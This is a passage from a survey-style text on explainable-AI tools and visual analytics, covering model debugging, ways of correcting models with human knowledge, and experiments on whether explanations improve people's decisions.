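In two of the case studies, users found programming errors. A researcher at a large technology company was examining a model already in use and found that the plot for one feature was flat for every record tried. The researcher had expected this feature to matter a lot, and traced the problem to a bug that kept the feature from reaching the live model. In the other, an engineer compared two versions of a model that predicted a patient's future health measurement. The first version's predictions were almost always higher because the code that prepared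 its data had swapped the first and last measurements.

Ordinary testing had missed the swapped measurements because the same faulty code prepared the training and test data, so the error rates looked reasonable. These cases are good evidence that the tool can help, since the users confirmed each fault in the code. But they also depended on the users' knowledge, because a user has to expect a feature to matter to recognize that a flat line is wrong.

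The third case is harder to interpret. MIT students trained a linear model to imitate Boston police officers' decisions about whether to search or frisk someone, using records of more than 150,000 stops. For many stops, the closest record with the opposite prediction differed only in the date, the time and the officer's ID. The students concluded that the officer was the most important input, which they had not expected. This finding is about their model, and an officer's ID might also stand for something missing from the records, such as the officer's assignment.

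Wexler and colleagues had hoped that journalists and activists would use the tool, but it requires a trained model and a data set, so most users had some experience of machine learning. The researchers also removed one of the linked views, in which moving the threshold for a positive prediction immediately rearranged all the dots. Users found the constant movement confusing, and simpler tables and curves worked better.

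### What a network learns about a whole category

The What-If Tool treats the model as a black box, while Summit summarises what happens inside an image network for a whole category of pictures. Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) used 1.2 million images to apply Summit to InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

For each image in a category, the software records which channels in each layer respond most strongly, then counts how often each channel is among them. It similarly counts which channels in the previous layer influenced them most. It uses the two counts to draw a graph of the most important channels and the connections between them. The user can look at example images for each channel and work out what it probably responds to.

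InceptionV1 is good at recognising a fish called the tench. Its graph for the tench included a channel that responded to hands holding fish and drew on earlier channels for scales, people and fish. Presumably many of the photographs of tench show anglers with their catch. This pattern could not be seen from the network's accuracy, and a heatmap of one photograph would not have shown how common it was.

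The counts describe what usually happens inside the network, but they do not show how well it would recognise a tench without the hands. To find out, someone would have to edit the hands out of the photographs, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag on the horse pictures. The channel names are also guesses that people made by looking at the images.

### When a projection misleads

Projections are among the most common displays in these tools, and they are easy to misread. A flat plot cannot preserve all the distances between records with 100 features, so each projection method preserves some at the expense of others. Older methods such as principal component analysis are fairly easy to explain because their axes are weighted sums of the original features. ActiVis uses t-SNE, a popular non-linear method that prioritises keeping near neighbours together.

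For each record i, t-SNE converts the distance dᵢⱼ to every other record j into a probability that i would choose j as its neighbour:

pⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all the other records. The software averages the two directions and rescales the results to get one number, pᵢⱼ, for each pair. On the flat plot it calculates a matching number, qᵢⱼ, proportional to 1 / (1 + Dᵢⱼ²), where Dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two dots. It then moves the dots to minimise

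Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Suppose two records are close neighbours with a p of 0.1, but their dots are so far apart that q is only 0.01. The pair adds 0.23 to the total, which the software can reduce by moving the dots closer together. A pair of distant records has a p near zero and adds almost nothing wherever its dots are. The distance between two well-separated clusters on the plot is therefore a poor measure of how different they are.

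Another reason the size of a cluster is unreliable is that the software chooses σᵢ separately for each record, so that every record has about the same effective number of neighbours. σᵢ is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones. This evens out the densities, so a tight group and a loose one can look the same size.

*t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2020) lists six pitfalls of t-SNE plots that Martin Wattenberg and others demonstrated in 2016. Distances and sizes in the plot are unreliable, the plot depends in complicated ways on the user's settings, its shapes are hard to assess and hard to interpret, and clusters can appear even in random data.

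The tool t-viSNE adds information that the usual t-SNE plot leaves out, showing how dense each region was in the original data and which dots t-SNE placed badly. It also checks how well the plot preserves neighbourhoods. For example, if eight of a record's ten nearest neighbours in the data are also among its ten nearest on the plot, the two lists contain 12 different records, and the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. To interpret a shape, the user draws a line along it, and the tool ranks the features by how consistently each one rises or falls along the line. This might show that a curved band of patients runs from young to old.

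Chatzimparmpas and colleagues write that the tool addresses four of the six pitfalls and partly addresses the dependence on settings. They left the problem of clusters appearing in random data for future work, which is a serious omission because investigations often start from a cluster. An analyst can check for this problem by shuffling the values of each feature separately, to remove any real structure, and running t-SNE again. If similar clusters appear, the original ones are not good evidence of real structure.

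Overlap can also mislead. Susan's question types overlapped on the plot, but a network uses all the dimensions of a layer and may be able to separate groups that overlap in a two-dimensional projection. She was right to look next at the panel of correct and incorrect answers, which did not depend on the projection.

### What 542 techniques have in common

Chatzimparmpas, Kucher and Kerren (2023), in *Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited*, collected 542 published visualisation techniques meant to increase trust in machine learning, up from 200 in their 2020 survey. Of these, 395 (73%) treat the model as a black box. At least 424 are designed at least partly for practitioners or experts in the subject, such as doctors, and only 104 are meant for beginners. More than half the techniques use scatterplots or projections.

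The survey defines trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It divides trust into five levels, because a person may trust a model's calculation but not the data behind it. The table shows how many techniques deal with some of the topics at each level, and one technique can count under several.

| Level | What the person has to trust | Examples, with the number of techniques |
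|---|---|---|
| 1 | The raw data | Reliable sources (43), an open account of how the data were collected (21) |
| 2 | The processed data | Comparing structures such as clusters (271), finding outliers (174), bias in the data (57) |
| 3 | The learning method | Understanding it (314), steering it (164), debugging it (129), fairness (29) |
| 4 | The particular model | Its performance (338), what-if questions (87) |
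| 5 | The evaluation and the user's own expectations | Checking results against measures such as accuracy (413), the user's bias (24), agreement among colleagues (21) |

The low numbers at the first level are worrying because several of the faults in medical models began there, including the X-ray network's reliance on the hospital. A tool that shows only the finished model's behaviour may reveal such a fault, but the user must know how the data were collected to explain it.

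The figure of 424 also needs care because it counts intended users. Andrienko and colleagues judged in 2022 that most visual analytics for explainable AI served developers. They argued that even a readable rule may mean little to a subject expert if nothing connects it to known causes. Their judgment is compatible with the figure, since designers may intend a tool for doctors but still build it around what developers want to see. The What-If Tool also drew a more technical audience than its designers had wanted.

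### Tools for the earlier stages

Chatzimparmpas (2025), in *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, notes that 345 of the 542 techniques mainly concern neural networks and only 114 focus on ensembles such as random forests, which often do better on tables of data. Chatzimparmpas and various co-authors built seven tools for different stages of a project, including t-viSNE. Three others show the choices that go into a model before it makes any predictions.

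*HardVis* (2022) deals with records that are difficult to classify. The user compares nine projections of the training data and divides the records into four types. The software then suggests records to remove or artificial ones to add, and the user checks where these records lie among the others before accepting or rejecting each suggestion. The researchers reported better performance on real data sets, and experts who tried the tool thought such detailed choices would be impossible without it.

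*FeatureEnVi* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2021) helps users choose which features a model should use. It divides the records by the probability the model gives them, so the user can see whether a feature is useful for all records or only for some, such as the uncertain ones. The user can then drop features, transform them or combine them into new ones, and check the effect on several measures of performance.

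*VisEvol* (2020) shows the search for hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the number of trees in a random forest. The software keeps the settings that worked well, combines some of them and changes others at random. The user decides how much to combine and change, then picks a group of models to vote on each prediction. The displays help the user find models that are accurate but different from one another, because voting doesn't correct mistakes that the models share.

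Chatzimparmpas is concerned about VisEvol's reliance on projections such as t-SNE. The same concern seems to apply to HardVis, where a misleading plot could lead someone to delete good training records. Chatzimparmpas also warns that data scientists may adjust settings until an explanation fits their own assumptions. Knowing the subject helps a person notice faults, but it can also make a wrong explanation look right.

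### Tools for comparing and checking explanations

Some newer tools display the explanations themselves, because explanation methods often conflict and users have few good ways to choose between them. VISAgreement interactively shows where feature attributions for individual predictions disagree. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (*XALIGN*, 2026) point out that it handles only attributions. Their tool of the same name puts attributions next to if-then rules taken from the same random forest.

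XALIGN draws a chart with a row for each feature and a column for each range of values. The colour of each square shows the average attribution in that range, and its size shows how many of the forest's rules use that range. The chart appears three times, once each for LIME, Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP, which is a fast version of SHAP for models made of trees.

The researchers trained a forest on data from 1,000 German credit applicants. The three attribution methods and the rules all linked long loans and large loan amounts to bad credit risk. The attribution methods also gave consistent results for whether the applicant had other instalment plans, but the rules showed the opposite effect. The researchers advise caution about features with conflicting results like these.

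Some of these contradictions may only reflect differences in what XALIGN counts. A rule deep inside a tree may apply to very few people, yet it adds as much to the square as a rule that applies to hundreds. In a second study, on weather data, one feature appeared in many rules for every class but had little effect on the predictions. Agreement between methods can also be misleading. TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP both estimate Shapley values, so their results are not independent, and all the methods can correctly describe a model that is wrong.

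All three experts who tried XALIGN agreed that they could identify the important features and that the display would help them avoid trusting a model too much. Only one agreed that they understood why the model made its prediction, and the other two were unsure. The weather specialist, who knew less about explainable AI, found it harder to connect the rules with the attributions.

*A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (Schuler, 2025) presents SAInT, which lets people without programming skills train models and view local and global explanations together. The global explanation estimates how much of the variation in a model's output comes from each feature, alone and in combination with others. In an example about survival on the Titanic, LIME, a local method, identified sex and passenger class as the main reasons for two predictions, but the global ranking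 put sex below class, age and the number of siblings or spouses aboard.

Anyone who knows that women had priority for the lifeboats would question that ranking. One possible cause is that the tool codes "male" and "female" as separate features. If the analysis varies them independently, it will create passengers who are both male and female, or neither. Schuler used the global ranking to choose two features to drop. Sex was not one of them, but a user who followed the ranking less carefully could have removed it.

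Readers can also misread a correct explanation. In *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations*, Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues (2025) built a tool that checks the reader's conclusion. The reader types what the chart seems to show, and a language model turns the sentence into a claim that can be tested against the data. The tool then highlights the relevant part of the chart or draws a more suitable chart.

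In one example, a user looks at a scatterplot of SHAP scores and writes that blood pressure contributes to increased diabetes progression in most patients. The tool rewrites this as a comparison of how many patients have positive scores and how many have negative ones. A new chart shows that negative scores are more common. The original plot contained the same information, but overlapping dots are hard to count by eye.

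The researchers tested the tool online with 25 people. When participants had missed an error in a statement, they spotted it 56% of the time after seeing the improved chart. The study had no comparison group, so some of them might have found the error simply by looking again. The tool also sometimes drew a chart with no clear connection to what the user had written.

### Too much data and too few tests

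A screen has room for only a small part of a large data set. The What-If Tool can load about 100,000 rows of a typical table or about 2,000 small images on an ordinary laptop. It keeps the data in the computer's memory, partly so that sensitive records don't have to be sent to a server. ActiVis can handle billions of records because it averages neurons' responses over groups of records and, by default, displays a sample of about 1,000 examples.

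Averages and samples make large data sets manageable, but they can hide rare faults. If a fault affects one record in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of containing an example. ActiVis lets users add their own test cases to the sample, which helps when they already know what to look for. An engineer who tried it suggested that the software also propose interesting groups.

Although there are many of these tools, evidence that they help is limited. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues found that 196 of the 542 techniques, or 36%, had no evaluation by users, and only 27 had a comparative evaluation. The share without user evaluation was 51% in 2020, so testing with users has become more common. Some of the 196 may have had thorough numerical tests, which can be enough for a new projection method, but a tool meant to help people understand a model also needs to be tested with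 users.

Most evaluations of the tools described here were small or informal. The bugs people found with the What-If Tool are stronger evidence than favourable comments, but Wexler and colleagues chose to report successes, and nobody counted the sessions in which users found nothing or followed a false lead. Fair comparisons are difficult, partly because few of these tools have a direct equivalent.

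Chatzimparmpas and colleagues suggest using simulated users to reduce the cost of testing. They also recommend calculating, as a benchmark, how much a perfectly rational user could gain from a display. If the display wouldn't improve even that user's decisions, the designers can drop it before recruiting anyone. If the possible gain is large, they still have to test how much of it real people get.

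## How can a person's knowledge be put back into the model?

A person who finds a fault in a model still needs a way to correct it. The doctor who reviewed the retinopathy network, for instance, could not use TCAV to correct its use of aneurysms. Someone who knows what is wrong can give the model more examples, change its features, penalise it during training for relying on the wrong features, or edit the finished model by hand.

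### Painting over mistakes

In interactive machine learning, a person inspects a model and corrects it in repeated short rounds. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003) popularized the term. *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, by Fails and Olsen, describes Crayons, the program behind that paper. They built it for designers who know nothing about image processing but want to let people control a computer through a camera.

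To make a hand tracker, the designer loads some photographs, creates one crayon for skin and one for background, and paints a few pixels with each. The software trains a decision tree on those pixels and shows how the tree classifies all the others. The designer then paints over any background that the tree mistook for skin and trains it again.

Each round of training could take no more than about three seconds, which ruled out neural networks on the computers of 2003. Fails and Olsen chose a rougher method of growing the decision tree, because designers could correct a slightly worse tree in less time than a better one took to train.

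Five people tried Crayons on four tasks, and stopped when 98% of the pixels matched a version labelled by hand. The average time ranged from 39 seconds for finding a laser spot to 5 minutes 20 seconds for skin, while a programmer might need weeks. People who painted a little and then checked the result finished sooner than people who painted a lot before looking. But 98% is a weak standard for some of these tasks. A laser spot covers so little of an image that a decision tree could pass by labelling every pixel as background. The researchers also seem to have measured the score on the same images people painted, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones.

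*EnsembleMatrix* (Talbot, Lee and colleagues, 2009) presents a tool that lets a user combine existing models instead of training a new one. The test used 3,030 photographs in 101 categories and eight models, each using a different kind of feature, such as shape or colour. For each model, the tool draws a confusion matrix, a grid with a row for each true category and a column for each predicted one. Correct answers fall on the diagonal, and patches of colour elsewhere show which categories the model mixes up. The user gives each model a weight in the combined vote, and can also split the categories into groups and choose different weights for each group.

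Five participants averaged 87.8% accuracy on photographs they had not worked with. The best single models reached about 65%, a simple majority vote 72%, and the best published combination 87.82%. The researchers got 87.3% with the weights alone, so splitting the categories seems to have added little. One participant split them so often that the model fitted quirks of the training photographs and did worse on new ones.

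It isn't clear how much of this success came from human knowledge. Few participants could tell why a model confused a particular group of categories, and several asked why the researchers hadn't automated the search. Talbot and colleagues conceded that a computer could probably do parts of it. Knox's course slides, *Interactive Machine Learning*, give another example, a 2010 tool called ManiMatrix. Its users edit the confusion matrix to change the penalty for different errors. This requires a judgment that a computer can't supply, such as how much worse it is to send a dying patient home than to admit a healthy one.

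### Correcting the reasons

With Crayons, a designer can see that the tree has misclassified a wall as skin, but not which features caused the error. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes software that shows the user the reasons for each prediction and lets the user correct those reasons.

Their prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. It uses naive Bayes, a simple model that combines the size of each folder with how typical each word is of it. For a word w and a folder c, the model estimates

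P(w | c) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

F is the number of times the word appears in the folder's training messages. The number p, normally 1, keeps the result above zero for words that haven't appeared in the folder yet. The sums run over all the words the model knows.

The program displays each word as a pair of bars, one for each folder. When the user drags a bar up, the software raises p. Suppose the model's vocabulary has 100 words, each folder's training messages contain 200 occurrences of them in total, and "Stanley" has appeared once in the hockey folder and never in the baseball one. The word's probability is 2/300 for hockey and 1/300 for baseball, so it counts two to one in favour of hockey. A fan who knows about the Stanley Cup might raise p for hockey from 1 to 10. The hockey probability becomes 11/309, and the word then counts nearly eleven to one in favour of hockey.

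This works because the bars show the model's own numbers, so a user who edits the explanation also edits the model. Changing a coefficient in a LIME explanation would change only LIME's imitation of the black box, not the black box itself.

Kulesza and colleagues wanted explanations to be accurate and complete without overwhelming people. They started the model with ten words, after finding that starting with 50 made it no more accurate. Small arrows show what each correction changed, and users can undo as many steps as they like.

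The researchers recruited 77 people with little or no experience of programming or machine learning, and gave them 30 minutes to improve the program's predictions. Each folder began with five messages, and another 1,185 were unsorted. Forty participants used the full version, and the other 37 used one without explanations, in which they could only label messages. The table gives accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of a folder's messages that the model finds with the share of its choices that are right. A perfect score is 1.

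| Average result | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Understanding of the model, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| F1 using the selected words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 using every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The last row comes from a later analysis, in which the researchers retrained everyone's models on a much larger set of words. The group without explanations did better because its members had labelled almost four times as many messages, but it never did better for the same number of corrections. Correcting the reasons therefore seems most useful when examples are scarce. Someone who can quickly label 182 messages may be better off doing that.

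The gain in understanding is probably smaller than it looks. During the test, the researchers gave a list of important words to the people who had used explanations, but not to the others. Most of the gap between the groups came from questions about words with no obvious link to the topic, and such a list would help people answer those. Both groups were largely unaware that folder size also affected the predictions.

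People rated the full version slightly more helpful, at 4.8 against 4.3 out of 6. DARPA found that people trust a system more when it can take their advice, but neither result shows that the advice was good.

### Non-experts against misleading words

A LIME explanation can't be edited in this way, but it can help a person decide what to remove before retraining. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this with their classifier of posts about Christianity and atheism, which relied on words from message headers and did badly on web pages about the two subjects. Ten online workers each looked at explanations of ten posts, with ten words in each explanation, and marked words to delete. The researchers retrained the classifier separately for each worker, then showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more workers, which produced 50 classifiers. A third round produced 250.

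The workers had no training in machine learning and didn't know the web pages existed. Accuracy on those pages still rose well above the original 57.3% after three rounds, which took less than four minutes each on average. Later workers also made up for poor choices by earlier ones.

The choice of posts mattered too, since ten random posts may all reveal the same few words. Ribeiro and colleagues got better results by scoring each word on its importance across all the posts, then repeatedly picking the post that added the most important words not yet covered.

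This was a favourable case, because anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, and deleting the word removes that feature completely. The workers couldn't have repaired the wolf classifier this way, because snow doesn't correspond to any single pixel they could delete.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

For an image, a person can mark the area that shouldn't matter. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use these marks in the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

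L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ [Aₙᵢ × ∂(Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)/∂xₙᵢ]² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. In it, yₙₖ is 1 if record n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to that class. The last term, also common, keeps the model's weights θ small.

The middle term is new. Aₙᵢ is 1 if the person has marked feature i of record n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. It multiplies the feature's gradient, so the term grows when the model is sensitive to a marked feature, and unmarked features add nothing.

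Suppose a logistic regression estimates the risk of pneumonia from two features of an X-ray, a shadow on the lung and the hospital's metal token. Each feature is 1 if present. One patient has both features and has pneumonia. A doctor has marked the token as irrelevant. With two classes, the gradient for the token is (1 − 2p) times its weight, where p is the predicted risk. The table compares two sets of weights, with λ₁ = 0.1 and the small last term left out.

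| | Shadow 1, token 2 | Shadow 3, token 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 3 | 3 |
| Predicted risk, p | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Penalty for the answer | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Gradient for the token | −1.81 | 0 |
| Penalty for the reason | 0.33 | 0 |
| Total | 0.38 | 0.05 |

The two models give the same answer, so the usual penalty can't distinguish between them. The new penalty favours the model that relies on the shadow.

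Ross and colleagues penalise the use of marked features rather than rewarding the use of the others, because nobody knows in advance how large a good feature's gradient should be. They also keep the marked features in the data, in case the person's marks are imprecise. The marks can differ between records, which suits photographs, because the same corner may contain a copyright tag in one picture and a hoof in another.

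To test the method, the researchers added a small grey square to a corner of each image in a well-known set of handwritten digits. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network correctly identified 99.6% of the training images but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares and trained with the penalty, test accuracy rose to about 96%, matching the same network's accuracy on unaltered digits.

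The researchers had marked every square, which would be a lot of work for a person. In a simpler test with small coloured grids, marking about 5% of the training images was enough to make a network switch from one rule to another. As few as 50 marked images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

Developers normally choose a setting such as λ₁ by testing several values on held-back records. Here, those records may contain the same misleading clue, so a model that uses it would score better. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalties for wrong answers and wrong reasons are roughly equal. If λ₁ is much too high, wrong answers barely affect training and the network does no better than guessing.

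Another method handles cases where nobody knows which reasons are wrong. The software trains a network, marks the features it relied on most, and trains another network that has to rely on different ones. Repeating this gives an expert several models to choose from. On the altered digits, one extra round restored the normal score. The method depends on what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which the same data support several accurate models.

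It seems that a network could satisfy the penalty and still rely on the grey square, because a gradient is also close to zero wherever the output has levelled off. A test of whether the network ignores the square should therefore also include changing the square and seeing whether the answer changes.

### A biologist and the sugar beets

Schramowski and colleagues applied this approach to a real scientific problem in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020). They trained networks to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus, using both ordinary colour images and hyperspectral ones, which record many more wavelengths of light. The networks scored nearly perfectly, which made the researchers suspicious, because the task is difficult and some infected leaves look healthy to the human eye.

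Grad-CAM heatmaps showed that the networks were using clues a biologist would consider invalid. Such clues can come from outside the leaf. The samples lay on agar, a laboratory jelly, and the researchers compared its spectrum under healthy and infected leaves. A plant biologist then constrained the explanations to match what she knew about the disease, and the researchers retrained the networks under those constraints.

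*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) classifies the penalty from Ross and colleagues as a form of explanatory interactive learning. In this family of methods, the next round of training uses the person's feedback on an explanation.

### Redrawing a curve

A person can edit an interpretable model directly, without retraining it. In an additive model, a doctor can redraw one feature's curve and know exactly which predictions will change. Suppose the pneumonia model adds −0.4 to the log-odds of death for asthma, and a doctor changes this to +0.3. An asthmatic patient whose total log-odds were −2.0 now has a total of −1.3, and the predicted risk rises from 12% to 21%. Predictions for patients without asthma stay the same.

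In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), Wang, Kale and colleagues, including Caruana, described GAM Changer, a tool for making such edits on screen. The user selects part of a curve and can move it, smooth it or make it rise steadily. The tool shows how each edit affects the model's accuracy, overall and for the selected patients, and keeps a history of edits that the user can reverse. Physicians have used it to examine and repair models of the risks from pneumonia and sepsis. Seven data scientists who tried it found it easy to use, but this does not show whether the edited models are better for patients.

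### Knowledge that isn't about one feature

Experts often think in terms that a model doesn't have. For example, a doctor may recognise a relapse in a patient's temperature chart, while the model has only 40 separate readings. Andrienko and colleagues note that researchers can already build in knowledge that someone has written down for a computer, such as equations or logical rules. They want to use visual analytics to collect the knowledge that nobody has written down.

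In one version of their plan, the expert groups the data on screen into meaningful concepts, and software learns to recognise those concepts. The doctor might mark several stretches of the chart as relapses. Training could then use "relapse" as a feature, and explanations could refer to a relapse instead of 40 readings. In another version, the expert groups a model's low-level explanations, and the software learns to group others the same way. In 2022 Andrienko and colleagues knew of many tools that passed a person's knowledge to a learning algorithm, but of none that also used it in the explanations.

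### When a correction makes the model worse

A correction that fixes one prediction can make many others worse. Suppose a model classifies film reviews, and 80 of the 100 reviews that contain the word "slow" are unfavourable. A user looking at one of the 20 favourable ones sees that "slow" caused the wrong prediction, and deletes the word from the model's inputs. This may correct up to 20 predictions, but it also removes a useful clue from the other 80 reviews, which the user never saw.

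*Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) combined experiments on people with computer simulations of users who chose the features for a text model. On average, the users' changes did not improve the model, and they could make it worse on new text by fitting it too closely to the examples at hand. The same problem appeared across different data sets, learning algorithms and amounts of training data.

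The online workers who deleted misleading words from the religion classifier got much better results, probably because their classifier had a serious fault that anyone could recognise. If a model has no such fault, a word that misleads it in one review probably helps it in several others.

Experts can be wrong too. A doctor may be right to distrust the lower risk the pneumonia model predicts for patients with a history of chest pain, but might also remove a real effect because it was unfamiliar, or correct the right feature by the wrong amount.

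Several of these tools have safeguards. Kulesza and colleagues included the undo button because users can make a model worse. EluciDebug also shows how many messages contain a word before the user adds it, which might have warned the person who deleted "slow". A developer could also require people to agree on a change. In the religion experiment, workers deleted about 200 words on average. At least half of the workers chose 174 of these words and all of them chose 68, so a cautious developer could delete only those 68.

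Testing every correction on held-back records is the obvious safeguard. This would catch the deletion of "slow", but a good correction, such as a higher predicted risk for asthmatics, could also fail the test. Ross and colleagues could show that their penalty worked because they had made test images in which the clue was useless. A hospital may have no such test. It then has to choose between the doctor's judgement and the test score. The best guide is whether the doctor can explain how the pattern arose and someone can check that explanation.

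## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

A doctor or loan officer who receives a model's advice has to decide in each case whether to follow it. In most experiments, explanations, which are supposed to show when the model's reasons are bad, have made people follow advice more often without making them better at telling good advice from bad. The exceptions are mostly cases where the explanation gave people a quick way to check the answer.

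### Counting the mistakes

Trust is an attitude, so researchers measure it by asking people. Reliance is behaviour, so they measure it by counting how often people follow the advice. The two can differ, since a nurse may distrust a program and still have to use it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found little agreement on how to measure whether reliance is appropriate. The simplest method sorts decisions by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. Suppose a program gives yes-or-no diagnoses for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them:

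| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Program right (80 patients) | 68 correct decisions | 12 mistakes (underreliance) |
| Program wrong (20 patients) | 12 mistakes (overreliance) | 8 correct decisions |

The doctor's overreliance is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and the underreliance is 12 out of 80, or 15%. The doctor is right about 76 patients, four fewer than the program alone.

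If explanations make the program more convincing, the doctor might follow its advice for eight more patients, four for whom it is right and four for whom it is wrong. The doctor would still be right about 76 patients, but overreliance would rise to 80%. A researcher who measured only accuracy would see no effect, while one who measured only how often the doctor followed the program would see an increase from 80 to 88 patients and might call it a success.

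This method also attributes to the advice mistakes that the doctor would have made anyway. In most of the 22 experiments, people therefore gave their own answer before seeing the advice. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, did this with 108 people, each answering 20 questions about planning meals for someone with diabetes. Wrong advice changed people's minds about as often as right advice did. They abandoned 94 of their 203 right answers (46%) when the AI was wrong, and corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers (42%) when it was right.

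Percentages from different experiments are hard to compare. Someone who guesses at random will agree with wrong advice half the time when there are two options, but only a quarter of the time when there are four.

### Why ratings and simplified tasks mislead

Asking people whether they like an explanation is much easier than finding out whether it improves their decisions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a language model, and rate out of 7 how well it justified its answers. Adding an explanation raised the average rating from 2.58 to 5.52 when the answer was right, and from 2.81 to 5.51 when it was wrong. People clearly preferred answers with explanations, but they gave right and wrong answers similar ratings.

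Confidence can also rise without any gain in accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 graduate students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer and then an explanation, and could change their answer after each. The explanation was either a heatmap or a paragraph from a language model.

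| | Accuracy | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

All the improvement in accuracy came from the AI's answer, and the explanation only made the students more confident. With 27 participants, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the explanation. But a survey of the students' confidence would have suggested a benefit that the accuracy figures don't show.

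Another shortcut is to test people on a simpler task, such as predicting the model's output. DARPA's evaluators treated this skill and performance on the real task as separate outcomes. Someone who can predict a model's output must understand something about it, but an experiment on apartment prices shows why the two outcomes should be kept separate.

### An apartment with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 online workers, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. In the main comparison, every group saw the same apartments and the same predictions. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its predictions alone or its coefficients as well.

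In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of twelve apartments. Those who had a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who could see the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best, so this version was the most interpretable on this simplified task. But they followed it no more closely than other people followed the eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the people using it, so they would have done better to follow it.

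The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than people who saw a black box, even though they should have been best able to notice the problem. On another odd apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model gave better estimates than people with one.

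The researchers repeated the experiment with prices a tenth as large, in case New York prices had confused people, and got much the same results. The other two experiments suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment. When participants estimated all the prices before seeing any model, those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than those shown it in the earlier experiments. When the researchers pointed out in a note that an apartment was unusual, the difference between people shown the formula and people shown the black box almost disappeared.

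This result counts against Rudin's case for interpretable models, since the formula was readable and perfectly faithful, but it doesn't refute it. A developer with time to study the coefficients might well have noticed the problem with bathrooms, while someone paid a flat $2.50 to price twelve apartments has much less reason to look.

Professionals misread these tools as well. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use additive-model graphs and SHAP plots on data with planted faults, and surveyed 197 others. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and often misused them, and few participants could accurately describe what the plots showed. The study did not measure how much worse their decisions were as a result.

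### When the model is better than the person

Many earlier experiments had reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was usually much better at the task than the people. In one experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time and people with the model 74.6%, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time, so it would have been more accurate to leave the decisions to the model.

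In an experiment like this, anything that makes people more obedient will improve their accuracy. Suppose a task has two possible answers, the model is right in a share *a* of cases, and explanations raise the rate at which people follow right advice by *r* and wrong advice by *w*. Their accuracy then changes by

a × r − (1 − a) × w

If explanations make people 10 percentage points more likely to follow a model's advice, whether that advice is right or wrong, and the model is right 87% of the time, people's accuracy rises by 7.4 points, although they have become no better at telling right advice from wrong. If the model is right half the time, the same explanations leave accuracy unchanged.

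Bansal and colleagues therefore chose problems on which the model was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some participants saw its answer with a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was either words highlighted by LIME or a phrase chosen by one of the researchers. On the reviews, the researchers paid an extra bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could earn just by copying the model.

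On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence score, and 88% when LIME's highlights were added. People working with the model beat both the model and people alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations to the confidence score did not significantly improve their accuracy. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations that highlighted or argued for the model's answer helped people when the model was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

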